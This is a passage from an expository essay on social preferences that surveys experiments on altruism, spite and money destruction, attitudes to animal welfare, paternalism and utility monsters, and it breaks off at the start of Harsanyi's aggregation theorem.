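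Holroyd's condition is also a good test of motive. Suppose Ben could fully acknowledge what he did, and make up for it, without any pain. This would satisfy someone who wanted acknowledgement, but someone who hated him would feel cheated. A retributivist who thinks he deserves to suffer would also object, but would want him to suffer only as much as he deserves. So retribution is a view about justice in the sense that its holder wants suffering only as a fitting and limited response to a wrong. It is still close enough to malice that people can easily mistake their own hatred for retribution.

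### Which differences are formal, psychological or moral

Malice conflicts with what its victim wants and gives the victim a reason to lie. Both differences from compassion are formal, given that people want their own suffering to stop. The stopping point is also a formal difference, but it comes from the scale of suffering rather than the sign of the concern weight. Two other differences are psychological. Few people would still endorse their malice after imagining themselves as the victim, and human malice is mostly selective.

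Malice is wrong because it is a desire for someone to suffer, and suffering is bad. The formal differences don't make it wrong. Two chess players have exactly opposed preferences about the result, and a scientist's curiosity may have no stopping point, but nobody condemns them for that. Hurka's account begins with the moral premise that suffering is bad. The four axioms neither contain nor contradict this premise, so a person who rejects it can satisfy them all while wanting Ben to suffer as much as possible.

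## How often do people choose to help or to harm others at a cost to themselves?

The earlier sections assumed a concern weight for Anna and worked out her choices. Experimenters instead infer weights from choices, by putting a price on helping or harming. Under the linear formula for money, someone who pays 20 cents to give a stranger a dollar has a concern weight of at least 0.2, and someone who pays 20 cents to destroy a stranger's dollar has a weight of −0.2 or lower. If helping or harming is free, the choice shows only the sign of the weight. These inferences assume that people act because of what happens to the stranger, and researchers often disagree about whether this is true of destructive choices.

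### Giving at different prices

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) tested whether people's generosity is consistent enough for a utility function to represent. They had 176 students from economics courses divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous stranger, eight times in most sessions and eleven times in the last one. The value of a token varied between decisions. In one decision, a token was worth three points to a student who kept it and one point to the stranger if passed on, and in another these values were reversed. Each point was worth 10 cents, and the experimenters paid out one decision chosen at random.

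GARP is the generalized axiom of revealed preference. If a student picks division A when she could have had B, she reveals that she likes A at least as much as B. Under the axiom, she can't then pick B when she could have had A with money left over. The axiom also rules out longer loops, such as picking A over B, B over C and then C over A. Some well-behaved utility function over the two payoffs could have produced her choices if and only if they obey the axiom.

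Eighteen students violated this axiom or a closely related one, but for most of them a tiny change to their choices would have removed the violation. Only three students, or 1.7%, were seriously inconsistent. The test was demanding enough for this to mean something, because in simulations 78% of people who chose at random from the eight budgets broke the axioms, and 95% of those who chose from the eleven. (The test is about whether people have a consistent ranking. It doesn't check the independence axiom, so it has no bearing on the parent who wants to toss a coin for the treat.)

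The students each chose consistently, but their preferences differed. About 23% kept everything, 14% always gave both people the same payoff, and 6% maximised the combined payoff by giving each token to whoever would get more from it. Andreoni and Miller grouped the rest by which of these patterns their choices most resembled. Counting exact and approximate matches together, 47% were selfish, 30% equalised payoffs and 22% maximised the combined payoff.

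For the students in between, Andreoni and Miller estimated this function:

U_A = [a·x_A^ρ + (1 − a)·x_B^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a is the weight on the student's own payoff, and ρ determines how strongly she reacts to the price of giving. Her concern weight when both people have the same amount is (1 − a)/a, which is how much an extra dollar for the stranger is worth to her relative to an extra dollar for herself. The weight falls as the stranger gets ahead of her and rises as he falls behind. The table shows the weights implied by the estimates and how much of the budget a typical member of each group would keep.

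| Group | Concern weight at equal payoffs | Keeps if giving $1 costs her $1 | Keeps if giving $1 costs her 50 cents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly selfish | 0.32 | 95% | 87% |
| Mostly equalising | 0.53 | 62% | 66% |
| Mostly maximising the total | 0.74 | 72% | 38% |

All three weights are positive and below 1. The mostly selfish student has a weight of about a third but still keeps nearly everything, because her weight reaches 1 only when she has about twenty times as much as the stranger.

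Zame, Tungodden and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Social and Personal Preferences*, compared people's choices about risks only to themselves, about dividing money, and about risky prospects that also affected another person. For a large majority, the three sets of choices were related much as the theory predicted. So someone's attitude to their own risks can help predict how they'll decide for others, as we would expect if one underlying set of preferences produces both.

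To test for malevolence, Andreoni and Miller also gave the 34 students in the last session fixed divisions of tokens, such as 10 for the student and 130 for a stranger, and let each student choose a single value for all the tokens, from 0 to 10 cents. In that division, lowering the value by one cent cost the student 10 cents and the stranger $1.30, so a concern weight just below −0.08 would be enough to make her do it. Eight of the 34 chose less than 10 cents in at least one of five such decisions, mostly in the two where the stranger had more tokens. Only one of them ever chose zero, although a person with a constant weight below −0.08 would have done so. Their ill will seems to have been mild and mostly a reaction to having less than the stranger.

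### Paying to destroy other people's money

People destroyed far more in the experiment reported in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001). Zizzo and Oswald brought 116 people, mostly students, to a laboratory in groups of four. Everyone first earned money by betting. The first two players in each group, in alphabetical order, got extra money to bet with and then a further gift, and everyone could see this on their screens. By the end of the betting, the favoured players had about £11 each and the others about £6. Each player could then anonymously "burn" any amount of the others' money, paying 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence for each pound burned.

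Nobody could gain money by burning other players' money, but 62.5% of the players did it, and the average player lost 48.7% of their earnings. The share was almost the same among players whose answers to a questionnaire showed that they understood the rules, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the burning. The price had no detectable effect on whether people burned, but it had some effect on how much they burned, which averaged about 525 units of the experimental currency at the highest price and about 940 at the lower ones. If people pay 25 pence to burn a pound because they dislike the other person having it, their concern weight is −0.25 or lower.

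Zizzo and Oswald's players had started from an unfair division, so Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, designed a "joy-of-destruction" game without one. Forty students at Tilburg University rated magazine advertisements for pay in fixed, anonymous pairs. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of the partner's earnings, with no cost or gain to themselves. In the "open" version, students could see exactly how much their partner had destroyed. In the "hidden" version, students also lost a random amount by chance, so a victim usually couldn't tell how much the partner had destroyed.

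Students destroyed their partner's money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden one. In the open version, destruction became rare after the early rounds but rose sharply in the last, when the partner could no longer retaliate. Abbink and Sadrieh conclude that fear of retaliation, not kindness, had held people back. Because destruction was free, the experiment can't show whether these students would have paid anything to do it.

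In *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009), Klaus Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann therefore charged players for destroying their partner's money, and had each pair play only once. Players lost one unit for every five they destroyed, according to Jeon and Mago's review of these games, *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (2026). Of the participants, 25.8% destroyed money when chance might have destroyed it anyway, compared with 10% when it couldn't have. Nobody had to fear revenge because there were no later rounds, so the difference suggests that some people will harm a stranger only if they can avoid looking responsible.

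Many others have since run games of this kind. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants in 38 countries. On average, people destroyed something in about 30% of the cases where they could, and destroyed 20% of the maximum possible amount. The rate was 60% in "vendetta" games, where players take turns to steal from each other at a cost, and 14% in cooperation games that let players punish one another repeatedly. Publication bias doesn't seem to have inflated these figures, since published studies report, if anything, less destruction than unpublished ones.

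### Why people destroy

The 30% figure is an average over very different situations, and much of the destruction may have nothing to do with malice. Zizzo and Oswald's players had an obvious grievance. Those who had received no gift burned other players' gift money much more than their betting winnings. Players who had received gifts showed no such pattern, apparently because they expected the others to attack them. One explained afterwards, "So I fried them first". But fear can't explain all the burning. *Fear the evil eye* describes a version in which only one randomly selected player's decision counted, so nobody had a reason to pre-empt or retaliate. Almost half the players still burned money, but the pattern again suggested that they cared about how much each player had.

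People also resent undeserved gains that aren't gifts. Jeon and Mago describe a 2025 experiment in which people paid to reduce the earnings of others who had used AI language models to complete their tasks. The people who paid seem to have been punishing what they saw as a shortcut, and envy of the money doesn't explain their choice.

Envy is a less likely explanation in the joy-of-destruction game, because both players expect to earn the same. Students who had earned less than average also didn't destroy significantly more. Rivalry could still explain the destruction, since someone who wants to be ahead has a reason to destroy the other player's money even when both start equal. Abbink and Sadrieh reply that people usually dislike being ahead as well as being behind, but those who destroy money may be exceptions.

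Fear is a more serious rival explanation. In Abbink and Herrmann's hidden version, 56.3% of the people who destroyed money expected the other player to do the same to them. The remaining destroyers made up about 11% of all participants. (Some of those who said they expected an attack may have been making excuses, so the true share of unprovoked destruction could be higher.) Another way to remove fear is to let only one of the two players destroy anything. Jeon and Mago report four such experiments, with mixed results:

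- In a game where players could disable each other for good, nobody did so when only one player had the power. When both had it, the rate was 77.8%.
- In a simpler version, 4% struck when the other player couldn't, compared with about half when both could. When players also had the option of defending themselves, most of those who had chosen to strike chose defence instead.
- In a third experiment, 15.5% destroyed the other player's money.
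- In a 2026 experiment with over 400 Americans, 11.5% did so when they knew nothing about the other person and destruction was free.

So people destroy much less when they have nothing to fear, but the rate doesn't always fall to zero.

Boredom and the wish to do what the experimenter seems to want could account for some of what remains. People given a single button labelled "destroy" have little else to do. Abbink and Sadrieh tried to avoid this by having students spend most of their time rating advertisements, and students still destroyed a great deal in the hidden version. But Jeon and Mago report that giving people a parallel activity significantly reduced destruction in a later study, which suggests that boredom matters. Zizzo and Oswald's instructions avoided the word "burn", but also encouraged people to practise on the burning screen, some of them for at least ten minutes, and players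 could easily have taken that as a hint that they were expected to burn.

In an experiment with 480 people in rural Namibia, the rate of destroying money was 15.8% among people who had to tell the experimenter what they had done and 29.8% among those who were anonymous only to the other participants. This is the opposite of what we might expect if people destroyed money to please experimenters. The rate was 19.4% when not even the experimenter could identify them, so adding secrecy from the experimenter didn't bring out more malice. Karakostas and colleagues find that people do destroy more when an authority pushes them to, although that result comes from a single study.

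None of these games measures pleasure, despite the name. Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus came closer in an experiment reported by Medical Xpress (2013). They asked 71 people to choose between unpleasant jobs. Of these, 26.8% chose to kill live bugs in a grinder, 26.8% to help someone else kill them, 33.8% to clean toilets and 12.7% to undergo a test of pain tolerance. The grinder didn't actually harm the bugs. The higher people scored on a scale of sadistic impulses, the more likely they were to choose killing, even allowing for fear of bugs, sensitivity to disgust and other dark personality traits. High scorers who killed bugs also reported more enjoyment than people who had chosen another task. This is evidence that some people enjoy cruelty, but the share who chose killing doesn't show how many people are sadists, because someone might prefer killing bugs to cleaning a toilet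 without enjoying either. Willingness to kill a bug is also weak evidence of willingness to hurt a person.

The evidence suggests that roughly one person in ten will harm an anonymous stranger without a grievance or fear of attack, at least when it costs them little or nothing. This is much lower than the headline rates, and it is an upper estimate for malice because rivalry, boredom and curiosity could explain some of the harm. *Antisocial behavior in experiments* (Sanjaya, 2023), a review of 46 studies, concluded that the main motives were pure spite and a wish to reduce inequality.

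### When the harm is pain

*Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2014) used painful electric shocks, which cause suffering in a way that losing a few dollars in an experiment doesn't. Participants chose between options with different amounts of money and different numbers of shocks. The participant always received the money, but the shocks went to the participant in some trials and to an anonymous stranger in others. In some choices participants could pay to reduce the number of shocks, and in others they could profit by increasing it.

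Most people gave up more money to spare the stranger a shock than to spare themselves one. Crockett and colleagues call this surprising, and later researchers call it hyperaltruism. According to *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, the model that best fitted the choices had separate numbers for aversion to one's own pain and aversion to the other person's. If a shock hurts both people equally, the result implies a concern weight above 1, whereas the money experiments mostly give weights well below 1.

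People didn't always refuse to hurt strangers for money. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* describes an online version with hypothetical shocks and money. Participants chose fewer shocks and less money in 46% of trials when the shocks were for somebody else and in 37% when the shocks were for themselves. In both cases, they chose more shocks and more money in most trials.

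A concern weight above 1 should also apply to benefits. Suppose Anna needs £3 to accept a shock herself and £4 to let Ben receive one, so her concern weight for his pain is 4/3. If she valued his money in the same way, each pound for him would be worth £1.33 to her, and she would take a shock to earn him as little as £2.25. Volz and colleagues (2017) tested choices of this kind in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*. Their participants were also more reluctant to profit from a stranger's pain than from their own but, contrary to this prediction, they were less willing to suffer for a stranger's profit than for their own. Volz and colleagues call the overall pattern "egoistically biased altruism".

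One utility function can represent both findings if it gives Ben's pain a large weight and his money a small one. But people may instead dislike profiting from harm they have caused, which isn't quite the same as caring about the victim. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* supports this explanation. It reports that hyperaltruism disappeared when avoiding shocks meant losing money rather than giving up a gain, even though a shock hurts the stranger just as much in both cases. The hormone oxytocin brought the effect back, and people who received it were more inclined to see the task as harming somebody. So a person's apparent concern weight for pain depends partly on how the choice makes them see their own action. I would therefore not read a weight above 1 as showing that people care more about strangers' suffering than about their own.

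### Benevolence is more common, and people pay more for it

*Social Preferences and Information About Effort and Luck* (Cabeza and Decancq, 2023) cites a review finding that usually more than 60% of people give something in the standard dictator game, where one person divides money with a stranger who has no say. Every dollar they give costs them a dollar. People take about 30% of their opportunities to destroy, and far fewer when they have no grievance and nothing to fear. Jeon and Mago note that when destruction has a cost, the destroyer almost always pays less than the victim loses. In Abbink and Herrmann's experiment, for instance, a concern weight of only about −0.2 was enough to make destroying worthwhile. We can therefore learn little from these experiments about how many people would pay a dollar to destroy a dollar.

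Population estimates are consistent with this. In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk (2019) sorted students in Zurich into types derived from the data. Roughly 40% were strongly altruistic and 50% moderately so, and both groups put a positive weight on the other person's payoff whether they were ahead or behind. The remaining 10% or so put a large negative weight on it when they were behind and were otherwise close to selfish. The analysis found no separate group of purely selfish people, and no group that wished others ill in both situations.

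People give less and destroy more when their choices are secret, so experiments on both partly measure how people want to appear. Students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment gave away 23% of the money when giving a dollar cost a dollar. Andreoni and Miller cite two studies in which even the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what, and there the averages were 9.2% and 15%. The earlier experiment, in which gifts shrank once people could also take money, also suggests that some giving is for the sake of appearance.

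Malevolence towards strangers also seems easy to reduce. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment in which 22% of participants destroyed money in the ordinary game, but none did if they had hugged beforehand. In another, describing the money as the group's common property reduced destruction almost to zero. But malevolence can also increase. In *Nastiness in Groups*, a study of more than 10,000 people by Michal Bauer and colleagues, the share of destructive choices rose from about 4% to 13% when people decided as part of a group, where no one could hold them individually responsible. Among herders in southern Namibia, 40% destroyed money in areas with poor grazing, compared with 23.3% in areas with better grazing.

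The same people can be generous and destructive. In the Namibian study, 16% of those who destroyed money also gave more than the median to a common fund. Concern for a stranger also depends on what people know about the stranger. Cabeza and Decancq asked 573 people in the UK how they would divide money with a hypothetical person. Respondents became more altruistic when they learned that the person worked hard, and less altruistic when they learned that the person had been lucky. In the 2026 American experiment, revealing the other person's political party increased destruction among both Republicans and Democrats. A single concern weight for "other people" therefore describes most individuals poorly, even if each has a consistent utility function.

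Fehr and Gary Charness reviewed the evidence in 2025 and argued that it makes little sense to design policy as if people cared only about their own consumption. Manski (2025) quotes them in *What is the general Welfare?* and adds that people who care about more than their own consumption needn't favour equality, because some want more inequality of particular kinds.

The experiments probably understate both compassion and malice, because almost all of them pair people with anonymous strangers, whereas most love and hatred is for people we know or groups we can name. For example, in an experiment with adolescents in eastern Slovakia, participants who saw their peers destroy someone's money were more than twice as likely to copy them if the victim belonged to the Roma minority as if the victim shared their own ethnicity. Participants whose peers were peaceful treated the two groups almost the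 same.

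## Do people have preferences about other species and about what other beings want?

Apart from the bugs in the grinder, the victims and beneficiaries in these experiments were all human. But Ben doesn't have to be a person in the formula U_A = u_A + c·u_B. If hens have welfare, u_B could be a hen's welfare. Anna can also have preferences about what Ben wants, not only about whether he gets it.

A utility function can include preferences about other species and about what other beings want, but these preferences are harder for an ethical theory to handle. A hen can't tell an economist how much she values more space, and we can leave someone with no frustrated desires either by giving them what they want or by making them stop wanting it.

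### Paying and voting for animals

*Directly Valuing Animal Welfare in (Environmental) Economics* (Carlier and Treich, 2020) reports that economists have published several dozen studies of what people would pay for better treatment of farm animals. People also vote on the subject. In 2018 about 63% of California's voters approved Proposition 12, which set minimum amounts of space for egg-laying hens, breeding pigs and calves raised for veal. In 2022 about 63% of Swiss voters rejected a plan to phase out intensive livestock farming.

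People tend to show more concern for animals as citizens than as shoppers. The two can be consistent, because one person's choice of eggs affects very few hens, while a law affects all of them and makes everyone share the cost. Carlier and Treich also mention the explanation that consumers persuade themselves farm animals are doing fine so they feel less guilty about eating them.

The amount people offer to pay is also a poor measure of their concern weight. They may, for instance, offer as much to save 10 birds as to save 1,000. If Anna had the same concern weight for every bird, saving 1,000 would be worth a hundred times as much to her as saving 10. If she offers the same amount for both, she may be paying mostly for the warm glow of having helped some birds.

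### Most people save the human

Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022), in *Humans first*, asked 250 Americans who should get a life-saving medicine when there was only enough for one patient, a mentally impaired human or a chimpanzee. They told participants that the two had the same mental capacities and could suffer equally, and excluded anyone who still rated the chimpanzee's mental capacities clearly lower. About 78% chose the human, and most of the others thought it equally right to save either. When the chimpanzee had the higher mental capacities, 66% still chose the human and 14% chose the chimpanzee. A further study added imaginary chimpanzees whose minds matched or surpassed a typical human's. In that study, 53% chose a human over a chimpanzee with a more advanced mind, and 29% chose the chimpanzee.

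Adults prioritize humans over other animals more strongly than children do. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) found in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* that almost all adults would save one human over even 100 dogs or pigs, while children aged five to nine often chose to save several dogs over one human.

People also find it more acceptable to harm a few animals to save more animals than to harm a few humans to save more humans. Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2020) found this in ten studies with 4,662 participants, reported in *Utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people*. The difference was partly because participants thought animals suffer less, but it remained when the researchers described the animals as able to suffer more than some of the humans.

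Most of these choices were about lives, so they don't settle how much people think an animal's pain matters. Two surveys asked directly how much weight public decisions should give to suffering in an animal such as a cow, compared with an equal amount of suffering in a human. Johansson-Stenman (2018), in *Animal Welfare and Social Decisions*, asked a representative sample of Swedes, and Espinosa and Treich (2025), in *Fairness Judgments About Animals*, asked 1,526 people in France.

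| Weight on the animal's suffering | Sweden | France |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than the human's | 3.2% | 21.6% |
| Equal | 49.3% | 41.6% |
| Somewhat less | 30.3% | 17.6% |
| Much less | 13.2% | 12.3% |
| Only as far as it upsets humans | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| None | 0.8% | 3.4% |

More than half of each sample asked for at least equal weight, which is hard to reconcile with the chimpanzee result. Espinosa and Treich themselves find the French 21.6% implausible, and suggest that some respondents wanted to express strong concern or were thinking of how badly the world treats animals. Faunalytics' *Making Space For Animals In Conventional Welfare Economics* reports that Johansson-Stenman also suspected bias and concluded from the detailed answers that Swedes overall want animal suffering to count for less than human suffering. The dilemmas are probably the better guide to people's concern weights,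 because they made people choose whom to sacrifice, while survey respondents only had to state a principle.

People can give animals a low concern weight without thinking that animals matter less. Many participants in *Humans first* thought that members of *any* species should put their own kind first. On that view, favouring humans is like favouring one's family, and an intelligent alien would do nothing wrong by saving another alien instead of a human. Other participants seemed to think that humans are worth more, whoever is choosing.

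### Counting animals through people, or for themselves

Welfare economics has usually counted animal welfare only to the extent that people care about it. If Anna would pay $10 for hens to have more space, the extra space counts as a $10 benefit, and if nobody would pay anything, it counts as no benefit. Johansson-Stenman calls this assumption "anthropocentric welfarism" and argues that economists should, at least sometimes, count animal welfare directly, in addition to its effects on people.

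Carlier and Treich defend counting animals' welfare directly with a story about superintelligent aliens who conquer the Earth. The aliens have a wealthy, egalitarian society and sophisticated theories of fairness that apply only to aliens. They enjoy eating humans but care about them to some extent, so they raise some humans free-range, which makes the meat more expensive. Few human readers would accept that their own suffering mattered only as far as it bothered the aliens. The story puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks animals should count only indirectly, though it doesn't establish that animals should count equally.

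The choice affects which policies rank highest. Suppose a village of 100 people can afford either to heat a shelter for 10 dogs or to buy better bedding for 1,000 hens. Heating would raise each dog's welfare by 2 units, and bedding would raise each hen's by 1. The villagers love dogs and rarely think about hens, so each villager has a concern weight of 0.05 for each dog and 0.0005 for each hen. Heating is worth 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit to each villager, and bedding 0.0005 × 1,000 = 0.5 units.

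| | Heat the dog shelter | Buy bedding for the hens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Villagers' total gain, through their concern | 100 | 50 |
| Animals' own total gain | 20 | 1,000 |

Indirect counting favours the dogs and direct counting favours the hens. Giving a unit of animal welfare a tenth of the weight of a unit of human welfare doesn't change the second result, since the hens still win by 100 to 2. (Adding both rows, as 82.8% of the French respondents would, raises the problem of double counting.)

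Budolfson, Espinosa and colleagues (2024) give real cases of this kind in *Monetizing Animal Welfare Impacts for Benefit–Cost Analysis*. An American programme vaccinates wild animals against rabies to protect people, pets and livestock. Economic assessments of it leave out the benefit to the foxes and raccoons, because nobody is paying for that. Americans have also switched from beef to chicken since the 1970s. The switch satisfies their preferences and probably cuts carbon emissions, but producing the same amount of meat takes many more chickens than cattle, and the chickens arguably have worse lives. People can also be wrong about what helps animals. They pay extra for products from small family farms, where animals are sometimes considerably worse off than on large ones.

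Indirect counting also adopts whatever attitude people have. If the villagers had negative concern weights for hens, it would treat the hens' suffering as a benefit. *Utilitarianism and Animal Cruelty* makes the related point that utilitarian arguments against cruelty ignore the pleasure people may get from their superior status over the animals they exploit. Direct counting still includes that pleasure in the total, but it also counts the animals' suffering against it.

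Anyone who counts animals directly has to keep apart three numbers that are easy to confuse:

- Anna's concern weight for a hen, which is a fact about Anna.
- The hen's capacity for welfare compared with a human's, which is a fact about hens.
- The moral weight that society should give to a unit of the hen's welfare, which is an ethical judgement.

Different species' capacities for welfare are very uncertain. Carlier and Treich cite an estimate by Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears based on the number of neurons in an average brain. By that measure, one year of human life is worth about 344 years of mammal life or 10,700 years of fish life.

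Counting animals' welfare directly doesn't necessarily favour vegetarianism. In Espinosa and Treich's model, farm animals exist only if people eat them, so giving more weight to their welfare increases meat consumption if their lives are worth living and reduces it if they aren't. Frequent meat eaters are more likely to believe that farm animals have lives worth living.

### Equality among humans against unanimity

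Animal welfare creates a problem for theories of fairness even when it counts only because humans care about it. Fleurbaey and van Der Linden (2021), in *Fair Social Ordering, Egalitarianism, and Animal Welfare*, study an economy in which each human has some private consumption and everyone shares one public good, the welfare of other species. They show that no ranking of outcomes can both favour equality among humans and always respect humans' unanimous preferences.

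An example shows how the two can conflict. Suppose Anna would give up $5 to have the village's hens kept well, and Ben would give up $1. Suppose also that a more equal division of money is better if the hens' treatment stays the same, and that two outcomes are equally good if Anna and Ben are both indifferent between them.

1. The hens live badly, Anna has $9 and Ben has $6. Moving a dollar to Ben gives $8 and $7, which is more equal and therefore better.
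2. Both are indifferent between that outcome and one where the hens live well, Anna has $3 and Ben has $6. So these are equally good.
3. Moving a dollar from Ben to Anna now gives $4 and $5, which is more equal and therefore better.
4. Both are indifferent between this outcome and the one in step 1, where the hens live badly and the two people have $9 and $6. So these are equally good, and the starting point is better than itself.

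The contradiction arises because Anna has more money than Ben when the hens live badly and less when they live well. Fleurbaey and van Der Linden suggest respecting unanimous preferences only when this doesn't make other species worse off. That rules out step 4, which replaces well-kept hens with badly kept ones. But the ranking now puts the outcome with well-kept hens above the starting point, though neither Anna nor Ben prefers it. More generally, Fleurbaey and van Der Linden find that combining equality with this weaker respect for unanimity gives a form of dictatorship to the people who care most about other species.

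### Nicotine patches and patient choices

Unlike hens, people can object when someone misjudges what they want, but others often overrule them anyway. In *Is Altruism Paternalistic?* (2007), Fredric Jacobsson, Magnus Johannesson and Lars Borgquist had people play a dictator game in which the recipient was a smoker with diabetes. Some could give money and others nicotine patches. Gifts of patches were about 40% larger on average, and when people could give both, more than 90% of the donations were patches. A giver who wanted only what the smoker wanted would have given money, since the smoker could spend it on patches or anything else.

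Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels studied the motive behind such choices in *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021). Their "choice architects" decided which options another person could choose from. Some options paid less but sooner, and others paid more but later. The architects often removed the impatient options, even when they could have given advice instead, and they believed that this helped the other person. They acted as if they wanted other people's choices to match their own ideals. They did not mainly remove the options they wished they could resist themselves. They also removed impatient options when no payment was immediate, so a wish to protect people from the temptation of immediate money cannot fully explain what they did.

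Removing an option changes what someone chooses but not what they want. Nicotine patches change both to some degree, because they help a smoker quit by weakening the craving. Someone who removes an option may want the other person to *be* patient, or may only want that person to end up with the larger payment.

### Making Ben mind less, or more

Suppose Ben lives by a noisy road, and his suffering is the amount of noise multiplied by how much he minds each unit of it. His friends and enemies can then change his suffering by changing how much he minds the noise, even if the amount of noise stays the same.

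| | Noise | How much he minds each unit | Ben's suffering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| A friend makes the road quieter | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| A friend helps him mind it less | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| An enemy makes him mind it more | 6 | 4 | 24 |

If Anna wants only that Ben not suffer from traffic noise, she has no reason to prefer making the road quieter to changing Ben so that the noise doesn't bother him. If she wants him to get what he wants, she has to ask him. He might be glad to stop noticing the traffic, as people are usually glad to get over a phobia. But if he were grieving for his wife, he might refuse to have the grief removed, because he wouldn't want to be someone who didn't mind her death. A wish to end suffering can therefore conflict with a wish to respect what the sufferer wants, even though both are benevolent.

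Someone who wants Ben to be thwarted could use the same method in reverse, by encouraging him to want something he can't have, or by getting him addicted to a drug and then withholding it. They could do this even after Ben has everything he wants.

Comments on the online essay *Humans are utility monsters* describe a view that treats both cases the same way, the "moral ledger" that the philosopher Peter Singer once proposed. On this view, preferences are like debts. Paying an existing debt is good, but creating one in order to pay it is not. Curing Ben of a desire cancels a debt, while giving him a hopeless desire creates a debt that nobody will pay. Singer rejected the ledger because it implies that voluntary human extinction would be a good outcome. New people bring new desires, and even satisfying them all would only break even.

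In the same discussion, one commenter tests whether people care about others' desires as such by imagining a choice between two equally able children, only one of whom will be born. One would want to be a great scientist or artist, and the other would want only to take heroin all day. The commenter prefers the ambitious child even if the other would have more lifetime utility. Another commenter replies that the ambitious child would probably do more for everybody else. The first then changes the example to people whose ambitions benefit nobody else, such as winning difficult video games, and still prefers them to people who want only passive pleasures. The second eventually admits to preferring an idle person who thinks about what he watches to one who doesn't, but would give up that preference for $10. These are the opinions of two people, but they suggest that a preference about someone's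 desires can survive when we hold the benefits to others fixed, and that it may then be weak.

### Three species that want to change one another

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's science-fiction story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), human explorers meet the Babyeaters, a species that has far more children than it can raise and eats most of them alive. The children are conscious and suffer terribly. But the Babyeaters' morality grew out of the practice, so they regard eating their children as the core of being good and pity the humans for not doing it.

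The humans want to stop the Babyeaters. Then both species meet the Superhappies, who have removed pain from their own lives and are horrified that humans let their own children experience pain, embarrassment and heartbreak. The Superhappies are much more powerful than the other two species and propose that all three change. Babyeaters would eat their children before the children become conscious. Humans would no longer suffer, and would take up a harmless version of baby-eating. The Superhappies would adopt some human and Babyeater values in return. In one of the story's two endings, some of the humans blow up a star to cut the Superhappies off from the rest of humanity, which kills everyone who can't leave in time.

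None of the three species is malicious. Earlier, compassionate people agreed because each wanted the others not to suffer, and the Superhappies' proposal would achieve that. Humans who reject it must want something besides an end to suffering, such as descendants who still care about what humans care about now. They could hardly object to the Superhappies overriding another species' values, because humans planned to do the same to the Babyeaters. They could reply that the cases differ in degree, since being eaten alive is much worse than heartbreak. They could also reply that the Babyeaters' children never agreed to be eaten, but the Superhappies could answer that human children never agreed to pain either.

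The story shows that benevolence towards other beings doesn't determine whose idea of a good life to use. Because it is fiction, it isn't evidence of what people would choose.

### The utility monster

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", which gains far more from any sacrifice than its victims lose. A theory that maximises total utility seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. *Humans are utility monsters* argues that most people already accept such a creature, because they treat humanity as one. For example, nobody counts the losses to squirrels in the valley when a government plans a hydroelectric dam. Nozick also considered people as "utility devourers with respect to animals", in a passage quoted on the website Reducing Suffering, and worried that a theory which almost always sacrificed animals would make them too subordinate to people.

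One commenter on the essay objects that the monster's enormous gains are facts about the monster's utility function, and asks why they should determine how much it counts in the commenter's own. They don't have to. Suppose the monster would gain 1,000 units from eating Ben's garden, and Ben would lose 6. If Anna's concern weight is 0.5 for Ben and 0.001 for the monster, letting it eat the garden adds 1 to her utility and subtracts 3, so she keeps it out. If she cared enough about the monster to give it the garden, she would be doing what she wanted. Another commenter concludes that the monster is an objection to utilitarianism but makes no sense as an objection to having a utility function.

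A utilitarian can't avoid the problem so easily, because utilitarianism counts a unit of welfare equally no matter whose it is. Giving the monster a weight of 0.001 in the social total would mean that its welfare matters a thousandth as much as a human's, and people justify ignoring hens the same way. Edgeworth accepted that some beings would get more because they could feel more. According to *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), he gave different weights to species, and even to groups of humans, based on their supposed capacity for pleasure.

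This approach needn't favour humans. The biologist Richard Dawkins, whom Carlier and Treich quote, suggests that an unintelligent species might need more intense pain than a clever one to learn the same lesson. If that were true and greater capacity meant greater weight, farm animals might be the utility monsters.

A utility monster could also demand very little. One commenter describes an innocent being that suffers unimaginably unless someone gives it five dollars. Anna could wish that no such being had ever existed and still want to pay now that it does. She might also look for a way to make it care less about the money.

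## What happens when every preference about other people is added up?

Utilitarians who count preferences add up people's utilities and rank outcomes by the total. If those utilities reflect concern for others, the total includes each person's welfare again through everyone who cares about it, as it included Ben's through Anna in the garden example. This double counting gives extra weight to people whom others love and less weight to people whom others hate, even negative weight if the hatred is strong enough.

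The best-known argument for adding utilities at all comes from the same 1955 paper in which Harsanyi distinguished subjective from ethical preferences.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism, but according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, they took it for granted that utilities should be added. Harsanyi derived the adding from three assumptions:

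- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- Society's ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent between them. (This is a weak form of the Pareto principle.)

It follows that society ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities. If society must also prefer a lottery that someone prefers and nobody opposes, all the weights are positive.

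The proof is short when there are only two people and every outcome we need is possible. We write (10, 4) for an outcome that gives Anna a utility of 10 and Ben a utility of 4, and W(10, 4) for the number society assigns to it. We set W(0, 0) to zero.

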